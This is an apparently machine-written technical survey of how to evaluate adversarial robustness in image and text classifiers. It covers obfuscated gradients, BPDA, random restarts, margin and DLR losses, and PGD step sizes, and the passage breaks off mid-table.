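Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in the adversarially trained Inception v3 network. One-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v4 gave an error rate of 36.3%, nearly ten points higher than those made with the network's own gradients. The network's gradients had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for a standard Inception v3, so they were not too small. But the average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was only 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the standard network.

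These networks learned to mask their gradients during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They call the effect obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable.
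- Stochastic gradients vary between evaluations because the defence randomises the network or its input. A gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the others.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run. Backpropagation then passes through what amounts to an extremely deep network, and the derivatives shrink towards zero or become enormous.

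Cross-entropy can also produce vanishing gradients on a very confident network, but that problem lies in the choice of loss.

### Substituting a smooth function in the backward pass

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the complete defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the troublesome operation with a similar differentiable function. The simplest case is a defence g that cleans up the image before classification, for example by JPEG compression. Its output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat its derivative as that of the identity function:

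∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute. With ten levels, it turns each pixel value x into ten digits, and digit k is 1 if x is greater than k/10. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. Small changes therefore have no effect, and the derivative is zero. BPDA replaces digit k in the backward pass with min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which rises with a slope of 1 once x passes k/10. (Rounding this function up gives the true digit. The paper has it rounded down, apparently by mistake.)

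Thermometer encoding was first tested with an iterative attack made by its designers, which left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 0%, and to 1% at about half that limit. Adding adversarial training had raised the claimed accuracy to 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original tests had already given a sign that the white-box attack was weak, because examples transferred from another network left 67% accuracy, less than the 80% under the white-box attack.

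BPDA has to keep the forward pass exact and approximate only the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was many times weaker or failed completely, because it was attacking a different classifier. BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly wrong.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

Expectation over transformation deals with stochastic gradients. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attacker maximises the average loss over all possible transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so k random draws give an estimate:

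∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(tⱼ(x), y)

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in every layer. Its designers had tested it only against one-step attacks. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Another defence enlarged each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 and placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, giving 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". However, an attacker only needs a fresh random sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

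### The nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set:

| Defence | Dataset | Limit | Obfuscation | Accuracy under attack |
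|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | Stochastic | 0% |
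| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | Vanishing | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | None | 15% |

The L2 limits are root-mean-square changes per pixel. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers did not intend it as a defence.

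PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model to move an image towards the normal data before classifying it. BPDA worked well against PixelDefend but fooled Defense-GAN on only 45% of images. Results from a third technique, reparameterisation, suggest that the idea behind Defense-GAN explains little of its success on the other 55%. The attacker searches over the generator's inputs z rather than changing pixels directly, so every candidate image G(z) is one the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found such adversarial examples for every image they tried. A perfect version of the defence would leave these examples unchanged, but the real version is imprecise and shifts them slightly, which often makes the attack fail.

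These results show that a low loss under PGD is weak evidence of robustness when the defence interferes with the gradients. They are consistent with the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that PGD is close to the best first-order attack, because BPDA follows the gradient of a substitute and the network trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar results by another method. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the average true inner maximum of the loss minus the average loss the attack finds. Any stronger attack therefore gives a lower bound on obscurity.

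Where gradients were unavailable or useless, they used SPSA, a method that estimates the slope from the loss alone. It draws a random vector v of +1s and −1s and computes

(L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)) / 2c · v

for a small distance c, then averages over many such vectors. Because c is not infinitesimal, SPSA can detect the overall slope of a staircase whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. With attacks of this kind and gradient attacks where these worked, Uesato and colleagues reduced PixelDefend from 75% to below 10%. On ImageNet, with a limit of only 2 brightness levels, a denoising defence fell from 75% to 0%. They could not lower the 47% of PGD adversarial training significantly.

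### Logit pairing

The logit-pairing case is more awkward for PGD, because the defence had no non-differentiable operations and no randomness at test time. Ordinary PGD could break it, but not with the settings its designers used. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to bring PGD adversarial training to ImageNet. They argued that such training teaches a network that an attacked picture of a cat is still a cat, but not that it resembles the particular picture it came from. They therefore added a penalty for differences between the logits of each clean image x and its attacked version x̃:

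J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²

Here J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, f(x) is the vector of logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried two methods that take less computation because they need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

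Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted white-box attacks at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their own PGD adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. As with 7-step PGD on CIFAR-10, that is too few steps for a random start, because more than a third of the entries of the perturbation would begin too far from a given edge of the ε-ball to reach it.

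In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released code from the default of 20 to 100 substantially lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0.6%, while an untargeted attack reduced it to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks, so this evaluation did not directly retest the published 27.9%.

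Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that the surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with lower loss close to the image. PGD needed more steps on this surface but still found adversarial examples. They also criticised the training objective because it included the loss on clean images and used targeted attacks, whereas the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues trains only on the worst perturbation. Resisting attacks aimed at one randomly chosen class is also easier than resisting attacks aimed at any wrong class.

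Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods on 1,000 images per dataset. They searched for the best step size and number of steps, then added restarts. On MNIST (ε = 0.3), they strengthened the attack from the default 40 steps of 0.01 to 200 steps of about 0.2, with up to 10,000 runs. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ε was 16 brightness levels, and they went from the default 10 steps of 2 levels to 400 steps of 4 levels, with up to 100 runs.

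| Dataset | Network | Default PGD, 1 run | Tuned PGD, 1 run | Tuned PGD, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing (released network) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
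| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Default PGD wrongly ranked the logit methods above adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no robustness on any dataset. Mosbach and colleagues had to train these networks themselves, and even under default PGD their MNIST network with logit squeezing was less robust than the original, for which Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% accuracy. But that difference is too small to explain a drop to 5.0%.

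Adversarial logit pairing did better in some settings. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the pairing penalty but no adversarial examples in its classification loss kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for one trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On MNIST, adding the penalty to this mixed training raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9%, but adding it to training on attacked images alone lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

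The loss histograms help explain why restarts mattered so much. For some MNIST images under clean logit pairing, only a few of 10,000 runs reached a loss above ln 10, the level that guarantees a wrong answer. Mądry and colleagues found tightly concentrated losses on networks trained normally or with PGD, but that finding does not carry over to networks with a bumpier loss surface.

### The arithmetic of restarts

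Suppose a single PGD run succeeds on image i with probability pᵢ. The starting points are independent, so the image survives R runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)^R. The expected robust accuracy on N images is

(1/N) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^R

Take 100 images, of which 50 never fall, 30 always fall and 20 fall with probability 0.05 in each run. The expected accuracy is:

| Runs | Expected survivors among the 20 | Expected robust accuracy |
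|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 69.0% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 62.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50.1% |

Averaging accuracy over the runs, instead of keeping the best result for each image, would give about 69% however many runs there were.

If each run succeeds with probability p, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 runs if p is 0.05, but nearly 3,000 if p is 0.001. If 10,000 runs all fail, p is probably below about 0.0003, but it need not be zero.

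Restarts also take a lot of computation. With 200 steps each, 10,000 runs require two million gradient computations for every image that withstands them all. Improving the attack to raise p often takes less. If better settings raised p from 0.05 to 0.5 in the example, ten runs would leave an expected accuracy of 50.02%, lower than after 100 runs of the original attack. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, tuning lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0% with only five times the computation.

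### Checks for a failing attack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected the lessons of these failures in a checklist. Several of the tests look for results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly:

- Iterative attacks should do better than one-step attacks.
- A larger ε should raise the success rate, and with no limit the attack should always succeed. At ε = 0.5 in L-infinity, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so accuracy above chance means that the attack is failing.
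- White-box attacks should do better than transferred examples and gradient-free attacks. This should hold for nearly every image as well as on average.
- Random search should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points on about a hundred images.
- Doubling the number of iterations should not raise the success rate. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks with steps of one brightness level usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations.
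- For a randomised defence, the attack should succeed once the evaluator fixes the random choices.

They also recommend using at least ten random starting points and varied attacks. BIM and PGD are so similar that running both adds little, and testing only with the attack used in training can overstate robustness. Evaluators should count an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 70, accuracy is 60% under each attack alone but 30% under both combined.

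The 2019 paper *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* describes a model that passed the gradient-free test, with a reported accuracy of 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks reached similar losses on most images, and SPSA did better on only a few.

The same test is less conclusive for logit squeezing on MNIST. SPSA left 54.1% accuracy, well below the 70.6% under default PGD, which correctly suggests that PGD was failing. But one run of tuned PGD left 39.0%, less than under SPSA, so the network would have passed, although its true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%. Ten restarts can also be too few. In the example with 100 images, ten restarts leave accuracy 12 points too high, and going from one run to two lowers it by only about one point, which could easily be mistaken for convergence.

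Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check, and that some of the strongest known defences fail some of them. They put more weight on adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. Later work developed such attacks both by hand and automatically.

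## The choice of loss: cross-entropy, margins and scale invariance

An attack can have enough steps and restarts and still fail because of the loss it maximises. Most of the attacks described so far used cross-entropy, whose gradient can shrink to zero when the network is confident. Other losses use the differences between logits directly, and switching to one of them lowers measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points on some networks.

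### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy equals −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is the probability p_k. The input gradient is therefore

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

The second form follows because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. Each of its terms is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class, weighted by that wrong class's probability.

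For an image with logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is true, the softmax weights on the three wrong classes are 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. Multiplying all of the network's logits by ten changes none of its predictions, but it reduces these weights to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 2 × 10⁻²².

In exact arithmetic, small weights would do no harm under an L-infinity limit, because the step uses only the sign of the gradient. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, where the values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. In the example, p_y rounds to exactly 1, so the coefficient p_y − 1 becomes 0 and the true class no longer contributes to the gradient. If the logits were a hundred times the original ones, the largest weight would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for single precision to represent. The whole gradient and its sign would then be 0, and the attack would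 not change the input.

### The margin loss and the DLR loss

The margin loss that Carlini and Wagner proposed leaves out the exponentials:

margin = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Its gradient puts a weight of 1 on the highest wrong class and 0 on the other wrong classes, however confident the network is. But its value grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

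They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss. With z_(k) for the k-th highest logit, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant leaves their ratio unchanged. Neither operation changes the network's decisions. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image, so a positive loss means the network is wrong.

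A targeted version aims at one wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4)) / 2)

The targeted DLR loss needs a different denominator because, with the original one, the loss would always be −1 when the image is correctly classified and the target class t has the third-highest logit. The DLR loss requires at least three classes, and its targeted version requires at least four.

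For the two networks in the example, the losses are:

| Loss | Logits (5, 3, 1, 0) | Logits (50, 30, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Margin | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR, second class | −0.44 | −0.44 |

Because the DLR loss is divided by z_(1) − z_(3), an attack can raise it by lowering the third logit, which brings the network no closer to a mistake. For example, if the top two logits stay at 5 and 3 while the third falls from 1 to 0, the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.4. Croce and Hein see the denominator as an advantage because it favours images on which the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is lower.

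### Rescaling the logits of one network

Croce and Hein showed how much the scale of the logits can matter by attacking a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues (2019) at ε = 0.031. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the predictions or the true robust accuracy. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

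On the full test set, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy only reduced accuracy from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the targeted attack ran once for each of nine wrong classes and the cross-entropy attack ran only once. But untargeted DLR with five restarts still reduced accuracy to 44.50%, so most of the difference comes from the loss.

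Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with five restarts on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference under L2 limits.

### Miscalibration in text classifiers

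A classifier is miscalibrated if its confidence does not match how often it is right. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that extreme miscalibration hides adversarial examples in text classification, much as large logits do in image networks. They trained a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa to sort film reviews into two classes, then divided its logits by a temperature far below 1. This raised its average confidence to 99.98% without changing any prediction. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

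This gain cannot be real robustness, because the two classifiers predict the same class for every text. The attacks search for changes that lower the predicted probability of the true class. When that probability hardly moves, the attacks have almost no information about which changes help. The problem therefore also affects attacks that use only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients.

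An attacker can undo the effect by recalibrating a copy of the classifier with a temperature fitted to clean validation data, searching for adversarial texts on that copy and then testing them on the original. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.82%. For a classifier that Raina and colleagues had made extremely underconfident, fitting the temperature to clean data lowered accuracy under another attack, DeepWordBug, only from 32.18% to 31.52%. Choosing the temperature that made the attack strongest lowered it to 21.98%, close to the unmodified classifier's 20.11%.

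Miscalibration can also arise by accident. An adversarial training method that normalises gradients appeared to raise accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 56.54%, but accuracy was only 18.36% after recalibration. Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation. Temperature scaling would make no difference with the DLR loss, which does not change when the logits are divided by a temperature.

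### One target class at a time

The plain margin loss always raises whichever wrong class is currently highest, even if that class can never overtake the true class within the ball. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues proposed the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* to avoid this. Each restart picks a different wrong class t and maximises only z_t − z_y.

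A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Let the perturbation δ range from −1 to 1, and let two wrong classes A and B have

z_A − z_y = 0.5δ − 1 and z_B − z_y = −1.5δ − 1

Class A's margin over the true class is at most −0.5, at δ = 1, so no allowed perturbation makes the model predict A. Class B's margin reaches 0.5 at δ = −1, where the model predicts B and the attack succeeds. If a margin attack starts at a positive δ, class A has the higher margin, so the attack moves to δ = 1 and fails. Half of all random starts fail this way, so at least one of two random restarts succeeds with a probability of 75%. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each class and always succeeds.

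Gowal and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. Ordinary PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one wrong class was reachable, the rate fell to 92.39%. A good classifier should leave few wrong classes reachable, so the advantage of targeting each wrong class separately should grow as classifiers improve.

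Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best perturbation if the classifier is linear, the allowed set is convex and there is at least one restart per wrong class. Under these conditions, each logit difference z_t − z_y is linear, so every local maximum is also a global maximum, which may not be true for the maximum of several differences. No such guarantee holds for deep networks, and they construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better. MultiTargeted needs many runs when there are many classes, but an attacker can restrict it to the wrong classes with the highest logits.

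Croce and Hein tested targeting separately from the choice between cross-entropy and DLR. They ran Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR and five restarts, and with targeted DLR on the nine wrong classes that had the highest logits on the clean image. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks, with cross-entropy for comparison. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, as did Carmon and colleagues, who added more data. Zhang and Wang used feature scattering, and Zhang and Xu used adversarial interpolation. Pang and colleagues' network is the version without adversarial training.

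| Network | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy, 1 run | DLR, 5 restarts | Targeted DLR, 9 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
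| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

For the network of Mądry and colleagues, all three estimates lie within two percentage points of each other. Their conjecture that PGD is close to the best first-order attack therefore survives a change of loss on the kind of network they studied. But it would be wrong if extended to PGD with cross-entropy on every network. On Pang and colleagues' network, that attack overestimated robust accuracy by 89 percentage points, as another attack that uses only gradients showed.

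Scale invariance does not solve a problem with the networks of Zhang and Wang and of Zhang and Xu. Untargeted DLR is already unaffected by the size of the logits, yet the targeted version lowered accuracy by a further 12 points on each network. Four additional runs are unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

On MNIST, untargeted DLR reduced accuracy further than targeted DLR on six of nine networks, by up to 1.41 points. Gowal and colleagues got a similar result on MadryLab's MNIST network, where MultiTargeted left 88.36% accuracy and a carefully tuned ordinary PGD attack left 88.21%.

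### When the highest cross-entropy is a correct prediction

Rounding and poor local maxima are failures of the search. Even a perfect search can fail with cross-entropy, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Their counterexample is a linear classifier with two inputs and the logits

z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The image is the point (0, −1), with logits (1, 0, 0) and true class 1. The attacker may move it by an L2 distance of up to 0.8.

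Cross-entropy is highest, at 0.97, for the perturbation (0, 0.8), which gives logits (0.2, 0, 0) and leaves the prediction correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) has the same length and gives logits of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the network predicts class 3. The loss at this adversarial example is only 0.92. Cross-entropy depends on the combined probability of both wrong classes, and moving sideways raises one while lowering the other. At the original image the two wrong classes have equal weights, so their sideways contributions to the gradient cancel.

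Restarts do not help, because cross-entropy has a single peak in this ball and every run that converges ends there. Maximising z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₁ separately gives an adversarial example each time. The ordinary margin loss would also work, except that the two wrong classes are tied at the original image and the attack has to pick one. The failure of cross-entropy also depends on the L2 limit. Within an L-infinity ball, the same classifier has its highest cross-entropy at the corners, which are adversarial whenever the ball contains any adversarial example.

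Robey and colleagues attribute the failure to attackers maximising an upper bound on the classification error. Training minimises this bound (which holds up to a constant factor for cross-entropy), so a low loss guarantees a low error. Maximising it does not guarantee a high error, because the loss can rise while the error stays at zero. They prove that the largest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. This result holds for any classifier, whereas the theorem of Gowal and colleagues covers only linear ones. But it concerns the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find.

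Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and returns the perturbation with the largest margin. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a much longer ensemble of four attacks, and took about a fifth of the time on average. Auto-PGD with a targeted loss and the same 30 steps did equally well or up to 0.13 points better, so the good results seem to come from targeting each class separately rather than from anything specific to BETA.

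Robey and colleagues also used BETA for adversarial training. A ResNet-18 trained against 10-step PGD was 46.74% accurate under that attack at its best point in training, but 39.90% at the end. With BETA, the corresponding figures were 45.67% and 45.39%. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the final PGD-trained network was 42.62% accurate under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that should not leave a higher accuracy than 10-step PGD. Training with BETA takes considerably longer because it runs a search for each wrong class on every image.

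### Imbalanced gradients, guidance and rounding errors

Even with a single target, the margin's gradient can mislead the attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes cases in which one term of the margin has a much larger gradient than the other. Suppose that raising an input by one unit lowers the wrong logit by 1 and the true logit by 3. The margin's slope is −1 + 3 = 2, so the attack raises the input. If the true logit soon stops falling, the attack ends at a correctly classified point, although an adversarial example may lie in the other direction, where the wrong logit rises. The paper's margin decomposition attack addresses this by exploiting the two terms separately. MultiTargeted does not remove the imbalance, because its loss for each target still combines both terms.

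The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) adds a term to the margin loss that uses the network's output on the clean image to find better gradient directions. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues introduced the attack in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020). They report stronger attacks on several defences and used the same term in single-step adversarial training.

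Another group of losses keeps cross-entropy but controls the scale of the logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, build on a 2023 loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It divides the logits by the gap between the two highest and then computes cross-entropy:

MIFPE = cross-entropy of T · z / (z_(1) − z_(2)), with T = 1

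The attack treats the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Both networks in the earlier example then have a loss of 0.461, and the three wrong classes have weights of 0.232, 0.085 and 0.052. Like DLR, this loss is insensitive to scale, but its gradient includes every class.

The value T = 1 came from experiments. Yu and colleagues derive a better value by minimising an upper bound on the relative rounding error. While the image is still correctly classified, this means maximising T · (1 − p_y), where p_y is computed from the rescaled logits. A larger T multiplies the gradient but also makes the network more confident, which shrinks 1 − p_y. With one wrong class, the best T is about 1.28, which improves the bound by 4% over T = 1. With nine wrong classes tied for second place, it is about 2.1, which improves the bound by 43%. Both gains are small compared with the many orders of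 magnitude that the division itself can recover on an overconfident network. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that their version beat cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They regard rounding error as a fundamental reason why attacks with cross-entropy overestimate robustness. Rounding error explains the overestimate well for the network of Atzmon and colleagues, but it cannot be the only reason, because the counterexample of Robey and colleagues works in exact arithmetic.

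### Where cross-entropy is still the better choice

On many ordinary adversarially trained networks, the gradient does not vanish and cross-entropy works well. Croce and Hein tested 24 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. On eight of them, one run with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by up to 1.9 points more than five restarts with untargeted DLR did. Targeted DLR lowered it further than either on all eight.

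Cross-entropy has a clearer advantage on randomised defences. Croce and Hein compared it with untargeted DLR in nine evaluations of such defences on CIFAR-10, and cross-entropy gave the lower accuracy in every one, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. An image just across the decision boundary may fool a randomised network on one run and not on the next. Maximising cross-entropy minimises the probability of the true class, so the network is more likely to stay wrong when its random choices change.

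Changing the loss cannot fix an uninformative gradient. On the k-winners-take-all defence, whose output jumps as the input changes, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

Attackers can also combine losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching between losses within one PGD run lowered robust accuracy further, by an average of 1.05 percentage points when cross-entropy alternated with the margin loss and 1.39 points when it alternated with DLR.

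## Step sizes and iteration budgets, from fixed steps to Auto-PGD

Besides a loss, PGD needs a step size and a number of iterations. Poor choices can make a network look several percentage points more robust than it is, and the best step size differs from network to network. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack, so the evaluator only has to set the number of iterations.

### How far the steps can reach

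Under an L-infinity limit, a sign step of size a moves each entry by a, so T steps move it by at most aT. An attack that starts at the original image can reach either edge of the interval from −ε to ε if aT is at least ε. From a random start, an entry may have to cross the whole interval, which takes an aT of at least 2ε. If aT is smaller, the share of entries that start too far from a given edge is

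1 − aT / (2ε)

Pixels close to black or white often have less far to go, because the valid range cuts off part of their interval.

Common fixed step sizes give very different reaches:

| Steps | Reach (aT) | Entries too far from a given edge after a random start |
|---|---|---|
| T steps of ε/T | ε | 50% |
| 7 steps of ε/4 | 1.75ε | 12.5% |
| T steps of 2.5ε/T | 2.5ε | none |
| 20 steps of ε/4 | 5ε | none |
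| 100 steps of ε/10 | 10ε | none |

Dong and colleagues' step size of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, suits only attacks that start at the original image. Mądry and colleagues used steps of ε/4 on CIFAR-10. A total reach (step size times number of steps) of 2ε is only a minimum, because an entry whose gradient changes sign along the way needs extra steps.

### Steps that are too small

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem with a small neural network that detects attacks in records of network traffic. They had rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, and they tested limits up to ε = 0.30. With ten steps of 0.01, PGD did less damage than FGSM, although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. They then varied the step size and averaged the network's accuracy over all the limits:

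| Attack | Reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

FGSM moves every feature by the full ε, but ten PGD steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10. With these steps, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.30 doesn't change the perturbation PGD finds if it starts at the original input. PGD began to outperform FGSM at a step size somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, the same interval in which ten steps become enough to reach the largest limit, 0.30.

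Rajhans and Khawarev give a different explanation. Ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.10, not the full 0.30 they claim. Clipping leaves an entry at the edge when a step would carry it further, yet they argue that PGD fails at small limits because clipping keeps it from the edge. They consider the effect specific to standardised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images. Their advice to use steps of ε/T would restore most of the missing reach, though it leaves no spare steps.

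### Steps that are too large

A sign step of 2ε takes an entry to one of its two limits from anywhere in the interval. PGD with steps this long therefore jumps between corners of the cube and cannot settle on a value in between. Croce and Hein compared three fixed step sizes with Auto-PGD, using cross-entropy, 100 iterations and five runs per image. Some of the accuracies were:

| Network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
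|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
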